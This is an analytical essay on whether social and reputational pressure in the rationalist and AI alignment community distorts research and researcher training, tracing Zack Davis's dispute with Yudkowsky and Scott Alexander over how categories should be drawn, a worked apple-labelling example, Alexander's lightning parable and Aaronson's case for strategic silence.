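# Whether social and reputational pressures limit alignment research and the training of its researchers

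## The claim, the people it concerns and its four steps

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, even when those systems are very capable. The field is young and small, and many of its members share friends, forums and funders. Some critics, including a few long-standing members of that circle, argue that social pressure within it has made the research worse. They say that people lose standing among colleagues for questioning certain beliefs, so people stop questioning them, and the field gets worse at the clear thinking about minds and language that its work requires. They say the field also loses people who could have learned the work.

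### Where alignment research happens

Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, and researchers disagree about what that field includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They also find that, in practice, researchers often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat bias, privacy and misinformation as side issues. Alignment counts as AI safety under both definitions.

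The field grew up largely outside universities. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and wrote about the danger of machines that improve themselves. A few academics followed, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that most other academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently.

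Universities have since become more receptive to it, but a growing share of the work happens elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers and control access to their own strongest models. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research also do this work, as does Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Many researchers post results on the forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, sometimes long before submitting them to a journal or conference.

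Two movements supplied many of the field's ideas and recruits and much of its money. The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded. According to *Rat Traps*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, its early members theorised about the philosophy of language and wrote small treatises on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Their common text was the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes the essays' implicit promise that there is an art of thinking better, and that whoever learns it can join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. Critics tend to judge the community against that promise.

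Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good with evidence and reasoning. It first focused mostly on causes like malaria nets and deworming, later made AI one of its top concerns, and became a major source of money and recruits for alignment research. American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding such work, so most organisations turn to donors. The best-known donor, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for very powerful AI, according to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving. Part of the money goes to field-building, which means funding, courses, fellowships and career advice intended to enlarge a research field.

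According to counts from organisations' websites in September 2025, about 620 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety at 68 organisations, and about 490 worked on policy, governance and advocacy at 45. The comparable estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Alignment researchers are only some of these staff, because the counts cover all of AI safety. The counts also miss many academics who do safety research without calling it that, and a number of Chinese groups.

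The field is small enough that one person can easily review another's work, live with them and help them get a grant. Transformer reports that a typical safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues and sometimes partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Its sources say that people mostly handle the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith. Even so, someone who falls out with the group risks losing friends, housing and funding at once, whereas a chemist who offends her department can still work elsewhere in chemistry.

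### The claim at its strongest

A social cost is what a person loses in standing, friendship, invitations, jobs or funding by saying or studying something. Reputational pressure is the incentive to avoid a topic or a person because of how the association will look to others. A protected belief is one that members of a group incur a social cost for questioning. Such a belief may be true, since the term describes only how the group treats doubters.

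The claim can hold even if nobody issues a ban or lies. Suppose a group protects one belief. Members who notice a problem with it keep quiet, because speaking up would hurt them a good deal and change little. They are also less critical of the arguments that support it. A bad rule in those arguments about what words mean, or which evidence counts, can then affect discussions of other subjects. Newcomers learn the habit during their training, and those who refuse leave or never get in. The critics add that this is a particular problem in alignment, because much of the field is reasoning about minds that do not exist yet, where no experiment will catch the mistake in time.

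Zack Davis, a writer in the rationalist community, came to this view through a dispute over whether people may draw gender categories partly for someone's wellbeing. In the discussion of his *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning*, he wrote that people who avoid a few sensitive topics to protect the rest of their work usually think their silence does little harm. He was disturbed that "the distortion didn't stay confined to sensitive topics". A commenter who agreed with most of his views on the underlying issues still called the dishonesty he attributed to the community "comically exaggerated".

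The claim can also be supported without relying on that dispute. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, believes that the same principles of agency apply at every scale, from a single mind to a society. If he is right, evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment, and researchers who avoid politically awkward material lose some of that evidence.

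### Four steps, and what would test each

The claim is a chain:

1. A social cost exists for questioning some belief.
2. That cost changes what people say or study.
3. The change damages the field's skill, or its selection of people.
4. Alignment needs what the field lost.

The claim holds only if all four steps are true, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the next. For example, a researcher might lose friends over an opinion but keep publishing it, and a whole field might avoid a topic without being worse off.

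That a social penalty exists is the easiest of these to document. Good evidence would be a case in which someone lost a job, a grant or an invitation and the people who made the decision gave the opinion as their reason. So would an anonymous survey in which many members of the field admitted that they would avoid a colleague who held it. It would count against the claim if dissenters kept their posts, won grants and got invitations at about the same rate as their peers. Fear of a penalty is not enough to show that one exists, because most members of a group can misjudge what most other members think, which is called pluralistic ignorance. Everyone may privately doubt a belief while supposing that the others hold it firmly, and so fear a punishment that nobody wants to hand out. That fear might still keep people quiet nearly as effectively as a real penalty would.

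Pressure can change what people say or study in several ways. Self-censorship means withholding a view or research question one would otherwise state or pursue, for fear of the consequences. Preference falsification means publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. Selective reporting is the subtlest because it involves no false statements. A person passes on evidence for one side more often than evidence for the other, which gives the audience a lopsided picture. Evidence for this step would include a gap between what the same people write anonymously and what they sign, or a sudden rise in papers on a topic after someone prominent makes it safe to study. This step would fail if signed and anonymous answers matched, or if people published despite the consequences.

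Damage to skill and damage to selection need different evidence. Evidence of damage to skill would be that people who excuse a bad argument on the protected topic then start accepting the same argument on an unrelated one. If they reason as well as anyone once the topic changes, the damage is limited to that topic. It may also be small. In the comments on Davis's *If Clarity Seems Like Death to Them*, one reader suggested that a group loses little by avoiding disputes it cannot influence, such as national climate policy, and loses much more when the avoided question bears on its members' own decisions.

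A selection effect is a change in a group's membership caused by who enters, is admitted, stays or leaves. If able people turned away from the field and named the protected belief as their reason, that would be evidence of harm, unless the field gained at least as many able people by having the norm. For example, an employer who turns down a controversial candidate may be trying to keep five others who would refuse to work with him, and the employer could be right that they would refuse.

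Whether alignment needs what was lost depends on what alignment research turns out to involve. If someone solved a stalled technical problem by being willing to ask an awkward question, that would be strong evidence that it does. Steady progress by people who never go near such questions would count against it, and much current work looks like that. Testing what models can do, or tracing the computations inside them, takes skills that a taboo on some social question may not affect. Ngo partly accepts this in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. He writes that an organisation hiring people for research directions it has already mapped out is not being totally unreasonable if it accepts a narrower intellectual climate. He worries instead about open-ended work on the foundations.

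### Four reasons a question goes unstudied

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who join alignment organisations become more worried about AI because of the evidence they see there or because their new colleagues are worried. Her study might never happen for at least four reasons, and we couldn't tell which applied from the absence of a paper alone.

Formal prohibition: her employer's publication review refuses to clear the study, and her contract lets it refuse.

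Asking the question could hurt her socially. Nobody forbids it, but two friends warn her that people will take it as an attack on the field, and the last person who asked it stopped getting invitations.

A funder may turn down a proposal because it has other priorities. For example, a foundation might like the proposal but have money for only one project that quarter, and instead fund a study of deceptive behaviour in language models because it expects that study to do more good.

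A researcher's idea may meet with a lack of interest. She describes it at lunch, nobody there thinks the answer would change what they do, and by the afternoon she agrees with them.

These reasons for not doing a study look identical from outside, but we can separate them by asking what would have to change for the study to go ahead. The obstacle was social pressure if a promise of anonymity would be enough, the funder's budget if a second grant would be enough, and a prohibition if only a change of rules would be enough. If no change would be enough, the researcher was not very interested in the study.

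Real cases are harder to classify. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts in a publication review, and that the prospect of this review shaped which projects people were willing to start. In that case a prohibition led to self-censorship, and losing friends played no part. People also dispute priorities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of work on reverse-engineering neural networks "misguided" and attributed it to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. Whether or not he is right about the funding or the science, a preference for certain research projects is not yet a taboo. But if a funder drops a topic for fear of how it will look, that is reputational pressure, even if the funder describes the decision as a matter of priorities.

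A researcher's lack of interest in a question can also come from her training. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that a field's boundaries shape what its members read, whom they collaborate with and which research trends they take seriously. Someone who trained within those boundaries may find a question dull because nobody around her ever worked on it. The critics would say that her lack of interest can be a result of past social pressure. They may be right, but the same reasoning could make any dull question look suppressed, so it needs independent evidence that the pressure once existed.

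### Why the claim is hard to test

Research that people decide against doing leaves few traces, and rejection letters rarely give candid reasons. Ngo describes an exception, in which an alignment organisation called Resolution offered him a research post and then withdrew it, telling him that his publicly expressed political opinions might make it harder to hire other researchers. He gives the organisation credit for making the offer at all, because he thinks many others would have turned him down earlier or never replied. If he is right, the case is known only because this employer was unusually frank. This is only his side of the story, and a commenter on his post thought the organisation was right to be worried.

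People who say a group excluded them may also be mistaken about the reason. A rejected applicant knows her own opinions but has not seen the competing applications. Davis distrusted the rationalist community's collective sanity because prominent rationalists did not accept his arguments. One reader of *If Clarity Seems Like Death to Them* replied that he had not changed his mind because he did not care about the subject and nobody had explained it simply enough, not because he was afraid. Others said that the essays were too long to answer. These are ordinary reasons for ignoring an argument, but a frightened person might give them too, so testimony from either side is weak evidence on its own.

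A survey of alignment researchers misses anyone the field's norms have driven out. The dissenters who do speak up are also an unrepresentative sample. Ngo says that the episode will not make him any less vocal, but that such decisions make it riskier for younger and less wealthy researchers to follow an argument wherever it goes. Counting the outspoken dissenters therefore can't establish whether many others disagree silently or none do.

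## The original argument about categories, language and alignment

Zack Davis's dispute with the rationalist community started with gender, but his complaint was about how words work. He argues first that people use categories to predict things they haven't observed, so some ways of drawing a category are worse than others. His second premise is that two of the community's most respected writers made an exception when the category was politically charged. His third is that people who bend a general theory of language under pressure are less likely to solve a problem as hard as alignment. Davis thinks anyone could accept this argument whatever they believe about gender, because the rule he objects to would be just as bad for any other category.

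### Categories as tools for prediction

Yudkowsky himself supplied the premise about prediction. In early 2008 he wrote a series of essays called *A Human's Guide to Words*, which he summarized in a list of 37 ways a word can be wrong. On his account, a person who meets something new notices a few of its features, assigns it to a category, and then expects it to have the category's other features. Someone who sees an animal with feathers and a beak expects it to lay eggs, and is usually right because these features occur together. The mistake that matters most to Davis is number 30 on the list, which is grouping things that aren't similar. Anyone who uses the resulting word will make bad inferences from it.

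*A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning* quotes several passages in which Yudkowsky insists that you can't define a word any way you like. He argued this partly because the brain sorts things automatically, so someone who announces a new definition will often keep drawing the old inferences, and so will the people listening. In his example, a person lists dolphins among the fish and insists that a mere list can't be wrong. Yudkowsky replied that dolphins don't belong on the list.

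Davis restated the theory in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), using examples unrelated to gender. Suppose an employer starts giving its line workers the title of vice president. The employer hasn't said anything false about what any of them does, but a stranger who hears the title now learns less about the person's job. In technical terms, the title and the job now share less mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing narrows down another.

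### Alexander's case for redrawing a boundary

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who became the community's most widely read essayist after Yudkowsky stopped writing full-time. In *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), he imagines trying to convince King Solomon that a whale isn't a fish. Solomon's word *dag* covers finned creatures that swim in the sea. Solomon wants to know whether whale oil should go to the ministry on the coast, which has ships, or the inland one, which has horsemen. Telling him about whale genes and tiny whale hairs gives him true information but doesn't show that he is misusing his own word. Alexander concludes that whether a whale is a fish, unlike whether it has hair, is not a question of fact.

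Alexander compares categories to national borders. A committee dividing a disputed territory can draw a stupid border, meaning one that serves nobody's aims, but not a false one. Turkey, for example, keeps a small piece of land inside Syria to honour an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks whose tomb is there. He thinks a category containing herring, dragonflies and asteroids would likewise be stupid but not incorrect.

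He then applied this to gender. Most people meet all the usual criteria for "man" or for "woman", but some meet only a few, and somebody has to choose a tiebreaker for them. He argued that this is a choice between conventions, so it can't be an error. He was writing as a doctor with patients whose distress threatened their lives, and he thought a slightly odd boundary was worth accepting if it saved a life. He wrote that there is "no rule of rationality saying that I shouldn't". He wasn't asking anyone to ignore the biology, and he supported using separate terms for chromosomes, anatomy and gender to be more precise.

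Davis accepts that categories belong to our picture of the world and not to the world itself, and that some useful definition of "woman" might include trans women. But he rejects Alexander's reason for including them. Without the two group names, the rule is that you may count an X among the Ys whenever something good would come of it, and Davis thinks hardly anyone would accept that rule for another pair of groups. He also believes Alexander is recommending what he condemned in a popular essay on what he called the worst argument in the world. Calling Martin Luther King a criminal is technically correct, because he broke segregation laws, but it encourages people to think of him as they think of a typical criminal.

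The two essays are partly compatible. A speaker who calls King a criminal hopes the audience won't notice how unlike a typical criminal he is, while Alexander proposed his boundary openly and explained what it would and wouldn't imply. But if Yudkowsky was right about the brain, openness doesn't fully solve the problem, because people keep making the usual inferences from a familiar word.

### A hundred apples

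To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a shop sells 100 apples, 50 labelled as cookers and 50 as eaters. Every cooker scores 0 for sweetness and every eater scores 10. A customer who can read the labels but can't taste the apples does best to guess the average sweetness for each label. We can measure her accuracy by her mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between her guesses and the true scores. With these labels she is always right, so her error is 0. If the apples had no labels, she would guess 5 every time and her error would be 25.

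Now the shop relabels ten of the eaters as cookers. The cooker label covers 60 apples, of which 50 score 0 and ten score 10, so her best guess for a cooker becomes 100/60, or about 1.67. She is off by 1.67 on 50 apples and by 8.33 on the other ten:

(50 × 1.67² + 10 × 8.33²) / 100 ≈ 8.33

The 40 apples still sold as eaters add nothing to her error, which has risen from 0 to 8.33. That is a third of what it would be if she had no labels.

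These numbers illustrate Davis's point, which holds whatever the shop's motive. If the shop tells no one about the new labels, the customer goes on guessing 0 for every cooker, and her error is 10 instead of 8.33. Telling her about them reduces her error, but most of the loss remains. She could avoid it altogether by memorising which ten apples the shop moved, but she would then be relying on her own private category rather than the shop's.

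The next customer is a baker who doesn't care about sweetness and wants apples that hold their shape in the oven. On a scale of firmness after baking, the 50 original cookers score 0 and 40 of the eaters score 10. The ten apples that the shop moved are sweet but collapse in the oven, so they score 0. With the original labels, the baker's best guess for an eater is 8, which is off by 2 on 40 apples and by 8 on the other ten:

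(40 × 2² + 10 × 8²) / 100 = 8.0

With the new labels his error is 0. The change that hurt the first customer is exactly what he needed.

| Labels | Error in guessing sweetness | Error in guessing firmness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 24 |
| Original | 0 | 8.0 |
| Ten eaters relabelled as cookers | 8.33 | 0 |
| A third label for those ten | 0 | 0 |

Neither way of using two labels is more accurate in general. Someone who cared equally about sweetness and firmness would find them almost equally good. Solomon is in the baker's position. He wants to predict where people will hunt the animal and with what equipment, and *dag* works well for that.

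Some boundaries can still be better than others. Real things have many traits, and Davis's case depends on those traits often going together. Suppose the ten apples resembled eaters in twenty ways and cookers only in firmness. Relabelling them would then increase the error on each of the twenty traits by 8.33 and reduce the error on firmness by 8.0. To prefer the new labels, a customer would have to care about firmness roughly 21 times as much as about each of the other traits. This is why Davis thinks short, common words should go to groups whose members are alike in many ways.

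Finally, suppose the shop relabels the ten apples for a different reason. The grower's family has always grown cookers, and it hurts him to see his fruit sold as eaters. The new label spares him that. His relief may matter a lot, but the table doesn't include it. The customer's error on sweetness still goes up by 8.33, and if nobody bakes, the grower's relief is the only benefit. Alexander would weigh that relief against the error and might well favor the new label. Davis thinks the man's feelings have no bearing on where the boundary belongs.

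Adding a third label would let both customers guess perfectly but would require one more word. Alexander suggests much the same for Pluto, which he would put in a group for objects that show the old scheme didn't work as well as people thought. In the gender dispute, however, both sides want the short, familiar word, so an extra term doesn't end the argument.

### Which purposes may shape a category

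Davis accepts that which traits matter depends on people's values. In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* he concludes that dolphins belong with the fish if you compare animals on the traits that finned swimmers share, and with the mammals if you compare them on the traits that mammals share. Neither answer is a mistake. But he holds that once you have chosen the traits, which things cluster together is a matter of fact, whatever you would like to be true. He criticizes Alexander for conflating choosing categories to predict different traits, as Solomon did, with choosing them to avoid making people sad.

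Commenters on Alexander's essay argued about a case from Indian astronomy in *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others*. Astronomers there tracked nine moving things in the sky: the Sun, the Moon, the five visible planets, and Rahu and Ketu, the two points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's. Eclipses happen when the Moon is near one of those points, so the list makes sense for predicting eclipses. One commenter objected that this grouping made it harder to find a simple explanation like Kepler's. Another replied that a category can be useful for one purpose and not for another. I see no conflict between these claims, and Davis's theory allows for both.

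The harder objection is that some labels aren't mainly for prediction. Alexander says he is happy to call gender dysphoria a psychiatric disorder if that means health insurance will cover the treatment. That label works partly as a rule because it triggers a payment, and people often choose rules by their consequences. Similarly, a deer that bolts at every rustle often mistakes harmless noises for predators, but it survives because missing one wolf is worse than running from fifty squirrels. One reply is that the deer should estimate the danger accurately and decide separately when to run. That works for someone who can keep track of both, but a small brain, or an insurance form with one box, may not have room for a separate estimate and decision.

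This objection seems to refute the claim that categories exist only to predict. It does not refute the narrower claim that people will make predictions from a label even if someone chose it for another reason, and that whoever chose it ought to admit which of those predictions will be wrong.

*Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries* (2025), an essay on concepts and coordination, starts with whether an embryo is a person. It treats that as a stand-in for several practical questions, such as whether the law should forbid abortion at a given week or discarding an embryo in a laboratory. A person might well answer these differently, so it is sometimes better to ask them separately than to argue about the big question. The gender dispute is similar. Someone who runs a sports league, a doctor who prescribes a drug and a colleague who wants to be polite all need to predict or decide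 different things, and there is no obvious reason why one boundary should serve all three.

Davis came close to accepting this in his *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, which he set up to keep arguments about his motives out of the philosophical discussions. A commenter called TekhneMakre suggested that "women" could name the people who want others to treat them the way they treat women. Those people are a real group with something in common. Davis replied that it was fine to have a name for that group, and to use "women" as the name wherever this caused no important confusion. He gave the example of ice, which is water in one sense but not in another. If you ask for water and get ice, you can explain that you meant the liquid, and the other person will say "Oh, okay." If people could do the same with words about gender, he wrote, he wouldn't spend so much time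 on the philosophy of language.

He thinks they can't because a dominant political faction doesn't want it to be acceptable to say which sense you mean. Much of the dispute is then about whether people in a particular society at a particular time can specify what they mean by a word without being punished, and a theory of categories can't answer that. Davis and his more careful opponents therefore disagree less about language than the length of the argument suggests. TekhneMakre thought so too, and said they both considered a word that tracks people's feelings rather than any actual group a poor way to describe the world.

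### Yudkowsky's thread and his clarifications

On 28 November 2018, Yudkowsky posted a Twitter thread for people he usually respected for defending unpopular facts. He told them that pronouns aren't facts, and that a rule about who uses which bathroom isn't necessarily a statement about chromosomes. He wrote that someone who changes their name or asks for a different pronoun is taking an action and isn't lying. He called anyone who thinks such actions are false assertions "ontologically confused", or confused about what kind of thing they are dealing with. In the replies he added that a speaker deceives nobody by openly using a word in a disputed way when everyone knows what it is meant to convey. People could still argue for a different usage as a matter of policy, he said, but they wouldn't be defending the truth. He said he wasn't taking a side on Twitter's rules.

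As a point about lying this is hard to fault, and Davis granted that pronouns and bathroom rules are matters of policy. He objected to the claim that someone who insists on a particular meaning after the word has been questioned is never defending truth. He couldn't see how this differed from saying that you can define a word any way you like. In the apple shop, for example, a customer who complains that ten of the apples labelled as cookers are sweet is correctly claiming something about which labels predict sweetness.

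A more generous reading of the thread is that Yudkowsky was correcting one bad argument and had no obligation to discuss the better ones. Davis admits that speakers can't attach a disclaimer to everything, but he rejects this reading because he thinks a famous teacher who refutes only the weakest argument on one side will leave his students thinking that side has no better ones. He also notes that Yudkowsky did include a disclaimer about Twitter's rules. Davis is therefore accusing Yudkowsky more of selective reporting than of falsehood, and the accusation depends on a guess about what readers would conclude from a short thread.

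Some of what Yudkowsky did later weakens the charge. After somebody sent him Davis's long rebuttal of Alexander, he replied to his own thread, agreeing that the rebuttal was "not ontologically confused" without judging its empirical claims. Davis was not satisfied, because this reply had one like when the opening post had 140. In September 2020 Yudkowsky clarified his position on categories in a Facebook post. He returned to pronouns on Facebook in February 2021, proposing that "he" should refer to whoever has asked for it, with a biological default for people who haven't asked. He argued that everyone has to use the same grammar, so it shouldn't commit them to one side's disputed theory. Davis answered that pronouns already lead listeners to expect certain traits, whatever anyone stipulates.

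The charge of making an exception for a politically charged category is weak against Alexander, who applied the same rule, right or wrong, to whales, planets, borders and gender. The essay about King is better evidence that he was inconsistent. He added a clarifying note to his post on categories in December 2019, five years after he wrote it. The charge is stronger against Yudkowsky, because his 2018 thread differs in emphasis from his 2008 essays. However, the essays were mostly about common nouns, while the thread was about pronouns and policies. Davis acknowledges this difference but doesn't think it is enough to answer the charge.

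Davis infers that social pressure caused this mainly from the change in emphasis, and he says it would make sense for a public figure to feel constrained on this topic. According to Davis, Yudkowsky acknowledged in a public exchange in 2021 that the community inevitably had some problem of this kind. That supports the idea that social pressure existed, but it doesn't show that the pressure changed what Yudkowsky wrote in 2018. He might simply have believed that calling a pronoun a lie was a bad argument and been tired of hearing it.

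### Nitpicking without censorship

Davis wrote that he was angry at the rationalists for making bad arguments and ignoring the obvious replies, not "for silencing me (which they didn't)". He thought they were very good at free speech by Berkeley's standards. Alexander linked on his own blog to Davis's rebuttal of his essay.

Readers of LessWrong were often welcoming too. According to *Carving / Clustering Reality*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* scored 122 points and drew 108 comments. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, which inspired its title, had 79 points. The essays are eleven years apart, so the comparison is rough at best, but an ostracised writer wouldn't expect to score that well. One reader, commenting on Davis's later essay *unnatural categories are optimized for deception*, said that his posts from around the end of 2020 had been really important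 to them and were a sort of return to form for the forum.

These essays, however, left the politics unstated. Davis has described *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* as a "stealth reply" to Alexander and Yudkowsky, in which an imaginary opponent speaks some of their sentences without attribution. He hoped that a post about dolphins would let both men correct the philosophy without appearing to take a side on gender, but Yudkowsky did not respond publicly. The post's popularity shows that the forum would reward the abstract argument, but it is harder to say how the forum would have treated the same argument with its application spelled out.

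In his account of what was going wrong, Davis distinguished people who try to enforce an opinion from people who know which conclusion is politically favoured and stop meeting their usual standards whenever an argument points the other way. The second group ignore the argument, raise small objections to it, or aren't interested. He called this playing dumb, though he didn't think it was conscious, and the objections felt relevant to the people who made them.

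Ben Hoffman, an ally of Davis who had written critically about effective altruism, thought this was too kind. As Davis reports it, Hoffman saw the endless nitpicking as an implied threat of exclusion. Each objection sounds reasonable and takes a minute to write, but a proper answer might take an evening, and by then there are three more objections. If the target ever stops answering, people remember him as someone who never dealt with the objections, and he gradually loses the standing to make his claim. They come to think of him as unreasonable and stop inviting him to things. On this account, a group can punish someone socially without being rude, and perhaps without any of its members knowing they are doing it.

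Davis saw what Hoffman meant but mostly took the objections as a reason to write faster and more clearly. I think what Hoffman described can happen, but Davis's story doesn't establish that it did. Honest disagreement also produces a long series of objections, particularly when the essays are long and the readers enjoy arguing. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether equally careful posts on safe topics attract fewer objections of this sort, and whether writers who stop answering lose invitations. We'd also want to know whether critics ever concede a point after a good answer. If they concede points about dolphins but never about gender, Hoffman is probably right.

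Davis, by his own account, also applied pressure in the other direction. He was trying to use enough "What kind of rationalist are you?!" pressure to cancel out people's fear of looking politically bad, so that they could consider the arguments. He admits that this went beyond exchanging information. Any measure of social costs in this community would have to include those that the dissenters tried to impose.

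### From a theory of words to alignment

Davis connects this to alignment with a short satirical story. Bob shows Alice a picture of a cat, and Alice says that it looks like a dog to her. Bob replies, in Yudkowsky's words from the thread, that she isn't standing in defence of truth if she insists on a particular meaning for a word, and that she is welcome to argue for a different usage as a matter of policy. Bob knows perfectly well what Alice meant. Davis writes that if most of your brilliant friends behaved like Bob, you would worry about whether they could do something as intellectually hard as AI alignment.

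Davis treats Bob's answer about cats and dogs as a symptom. Someone who reasons well should get an easy question right even when the answer doesn't matter, so a failure on one is evidence about how he will do on hard ones. Davis also argues that the failure itself does harm, because defending one bad conclusion forces people to distort the general principles that would expose it. He credits that idea to Alexander, who had put it in a parable about lightning. The two arguments need different evidence. To support the first, it would be enough to find that people who reason badly about protected topics also do worse technical work, but the second requires evidence that the same people get worse over time.

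Bob is weaker evidence of a symptom than he seems. Clever people often reason badly about politics and still do excellent work. Bob's reply is also about a photograph of a dog, where no one's wellbeing is involved and there is no real dispute over which traits matter, whereas Alexander's argument dealt with people who fit some of the criteria and not others. Davis himself says that satire is a weak form of argument because a doubter can find some difference between the joke and the real case, and here the two sides disagree about that difference.

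Davis held the rationalist community to a higher standard than others because it had promised an art of thinking better. He argued that if rationalists would give up correct reasoning when it made people sad, the reason for expecting them to succeed at alignment was gone. That is a fair test of the community's own claims, but a weaker test of alignment research as a whole, which now employs many people who have never heard of the thread and never made that promise.

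Many readers thought the conclusion went far beyond the evidence. The commenter who called Davis's accusations "comically exaggerated" couldn't recall any major LessWrong contributor other than Davis discussing gender, and didn't think a few tweets asking people to be considerate could justify so much alarm. Another said that after reading or skimming more than 40,000 words he thought no worse of anyone Davis accused. A reader can believe that Alexander was wrong about words, and that Yudkowsky should have been clearer, and still doubt that either mistake is much evidence about the community's ability to do technical research.

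The link between this argument and the training of researchers is a reconstruction from two things Davis says. He learned how to think from Yudkowsky's essays, which he says "taught me everything I know". He also came to believe that good arguments don't spread through the community on their merits. In his view, people like Alexander and Yudkowsky became prominent mostly because they wrote entertainingly, and everyone else absorbed parts of their worldview. If newcomers learn this way, including those who go on to work on alignment, they pick up famous writers' mistakes without hearing corrections from obscure writers.

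This is plausible for people who came into the field through the essays, but doubtful for those who learned about concepts elsewhere. Gregory Murphy, a psychologist who studies categories, told The MIT Press Reader in *How We Sort the World* that we have learned important things about them from fifty years of research, with contributions from philosophy, linguistics and anthropology as well as psychology. A student can learn from that work without reading any of the forum's essays. A bad lesson from a famous blogger would do her lasting harm only if she met it first and never checked it against other sources.

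## Checking the mechanism: how one protected belief could damage other reasoning

Alexander wrote the parable about lightning, which Davis relies on, in response to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had asked how an honest researcher should live under an official belief he thinks is false. Alexander and Aaronson both wrote about Andrei Kolmogorov, the mathematician who laid the foundations of modern probability theory and kept quiet about politics throughout Stalin's purges.

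### A false belief about lightning

In *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (2017), Alexander imagines that every government, church and funding agency starts insisting that thunder comes before lightning. The official explanation is that moisture in a storm slows light down. Nothing practical depends on the order, and even meteorologists hardly care.

Alexander thinks the harm would spread anyway. The authorities can't admit that the belief is a pretence, so they have to claim that they love truth and have discovered that thunder comes first. Sincere people believe that the authorities love truth and send them polite corrections. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich did something similar when he wrote to Stalin's government to explain that it was running the economy badly, and historians are baffled that he survived. The people most likely to notice the mistake about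 lightning are curious and observant, so they get most of the punishment. Good teachers produce more students who notice it, so the authorities fire them and promote dull ones. Other opinions common among the heretics become embarrassing too, because opponents can point out how many of the people who hold them reject the official view of lightning.

Davis cares most about the part of the parable that deals with physics. To defend the official order, people have to calculate the speed of light one way in storms and another way everywhere else. A student who accepts this learns that a general law can have exceptions wherever they are convenient. Alexander considers this the biggest threat, because it undermines the idea that all knowledge fits together.

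Firing curious people changes who is in the field. The exception for storms can also damage the thinking of those who remain, but only if they reason from the false rule. A meteorologist who recites the rule at official dinners and ignores it at work is no worse at meteorology, but her students may not know that she is pretending. Alexander says that silence is harmless only when it is common knowledge that the belief is false, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He adds that this never happens while the belief is still an orthodoxy.

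A reader called hnau objected that anyone can check the order of thunder and lightning, and that the false belief is useless to the society that enforces it. Real orthodoxies are usually harder to check and exist for a reason. This weakens the parable, because a belief that is hard to check conflicts with fewer observations and so needs fewer exceptions to protect it. The parable's punishments are also extreme. Alexander's heretics lose their careers or lives, while an alignment researcher who asks an awkward question might lose some friends or a job offer.

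### Why silence may still be wise

In *The Kolmogorov option*, Aaronson defends keeping quiet. He thinks Kolmogorov knew better than to pick fights he couldn't win. Instead, Kolmogorov founded schools for mathematically gifted children, protected Jewish researchers and made himself useful to the state. Aaronson's general advice is to build "fortresses of truth" in subjects the authorities don't understand or care about, such as pure mathematics, butterfly taxonomy or irregular verbs. The people inside can then wait until the ruling ideology is weak enough for them to bring it down together.

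His reasoning depends on the claim that a single protest achieves little. In the societies he has in mind, nearly everyone already knows the truth on some level, so the dissenter tells them nothing new. Officials who sincerely believe the ideology will see a well-argued case as the work of a craftier enemy, so a better argument can lead to a harsher punishment. If dissenters come forward one at a time, the authorities can defeat each one and grow bolder.

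Aaronson also has a reason for silence other than fear. He regards telling the truth as a central duty, but he goes to great lengths to avoid hurting people or discouraging anyone from entering science, and he says this often takes priority. Someone who stays out of the gender dispute may have the same reason, and an observer couldn't easily tell her kindness from self-censorship.

Kolmogorov's approach had drawbacks. In 1936 he joined other mathematicians in testifying against his former mentor, Nikolai Luzin, by many accounts because the police were blackmailing him. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that many people died because of Lysenkoism, the false theory of heredity that the Soviet state imposed on biology and farming, so even a small chance of stopping it might have justified the risk. Another asked how much the argument depends on the physical danger Kolmogorov faced. A researcher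 in Berkeley has a weaker excuse for silence than Kolmogorov did, but she is also under much less pressure.

Alexander calls Kolmogorov's approach a "band-aid", though he doesn't oppose it. He thinks the people who understand the situation should also run a whisper network to tell newcomers privately which beliefs are pretences, which questions are dangerous and which heresies really are wrong. This would help a student with well-connected friends, but someone in another country who learns about alignment from public essays would hear only the official version.

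### Doubts that nobody can count

Preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's views under social pressure, can keep a belief publicly accepted when almost nobody holds it. The economist Timur Kuran explained how in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People get some satisfaction from saying what they think, but they also care how others will react, which depends on what everyone else appears to believe. Each person who hides a doubt makes the belief look more popular, which makes it harder for the next person to speak.

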